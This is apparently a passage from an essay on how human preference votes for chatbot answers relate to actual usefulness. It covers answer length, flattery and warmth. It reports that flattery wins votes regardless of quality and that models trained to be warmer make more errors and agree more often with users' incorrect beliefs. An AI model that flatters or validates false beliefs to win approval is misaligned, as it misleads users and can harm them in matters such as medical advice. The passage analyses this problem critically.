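Prolific found that wordier answers don't win, while longer answers won much more often in MultiPref and in the votes collected by Scale AI. These findings may still be compatible. Prolific's wordiness score appears to come from an AI judge, which may have penalized padding rather than counted words, and Prolific says thorough answers win because they are complete. Its participants also judged whole conversations about their own concerns, so they had more reason to notice wasted time than someone comparing two texts about another person's problem.

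These results show that people often agree with an AI judge about which answer was more effective, but nobody measured what the users achieved, which weakens the results' support for ratings. Other figures from Prolific imply that the two kinds of win make up only about a quarter of the votes, so the ratio of 2.49 doesn't explain most choices. The gap between the two kinds of win shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific thinks this is because models have become more alike in substance, so style decides more of the votes.

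Flattery also won votes regardless of the answer's quality. Its odds ratio is 1.33 without the adjustment for model strength, and Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn a bonus for flattery more than twice its real size. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that flatter, but this explanation is hard to follow because weak models lose more often and should lower the unadjusted figure. Raters also slightly disfavoured answers whose confidence better matched the evidence (an odds ratio of 0.91). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received the highest scores for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half for preference.

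Raters can reasonably prefer the warmer of two accurate answers, but training on that preference may produce a less accurate assistant. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect beliefs. But training an assistant to be less warm risks lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people felt less respected by an assistant with an objective manner than by the ordinary version or either of two flattering ones.

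### Mistakes and differences of goal

When a rating and a measured result disagree, it helps to ask whether the rater would change the rating after learning the facts. The French voters who called a text incorrect because it appeared all at once presumably would, and so would readers who believed a fluent but false answer. The developers METR studied, who thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, were also mistaken about a fact. Developers of AI systems can reduce such errors by giving raters more time, a way to check the answer, or a measurement of the result.

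A patient may prefer a long, kind reply to a short, blunt one even while knowing exactly what they are giving up. So may someone who wants a chatbot to settle a trivial choice. These preferences reflect different goals, and more careful raters would still have them. The developer has to decide which goal the assistant should serve, or let the user decide.

Some ratings fail to measure usefulness, even though the rater is neither mistaken nor pursuing a different goal, because they are given too early or by someone who doesn't have to use the answer. The shopper who gives a high score at the end of a chat can't yet know that the television lacks 8K. A paid rater may judge correctly that one answer is more complete, but doesn't have to find the important line in it while using it to do a job.

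A score can also be accurate for one purpose but misleading for another. Someone who expected a weak model may rate it highly because it was better than they expected. That score accurately reports their reaction, but a company would be wrong to treat it as proof that the model is better than its rivals. Flattery is the hardest case, because a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether they are rewarding a user's enjoyment of praise, which is a matter of taste, or the user's belief in undeserved praise, which is an error.
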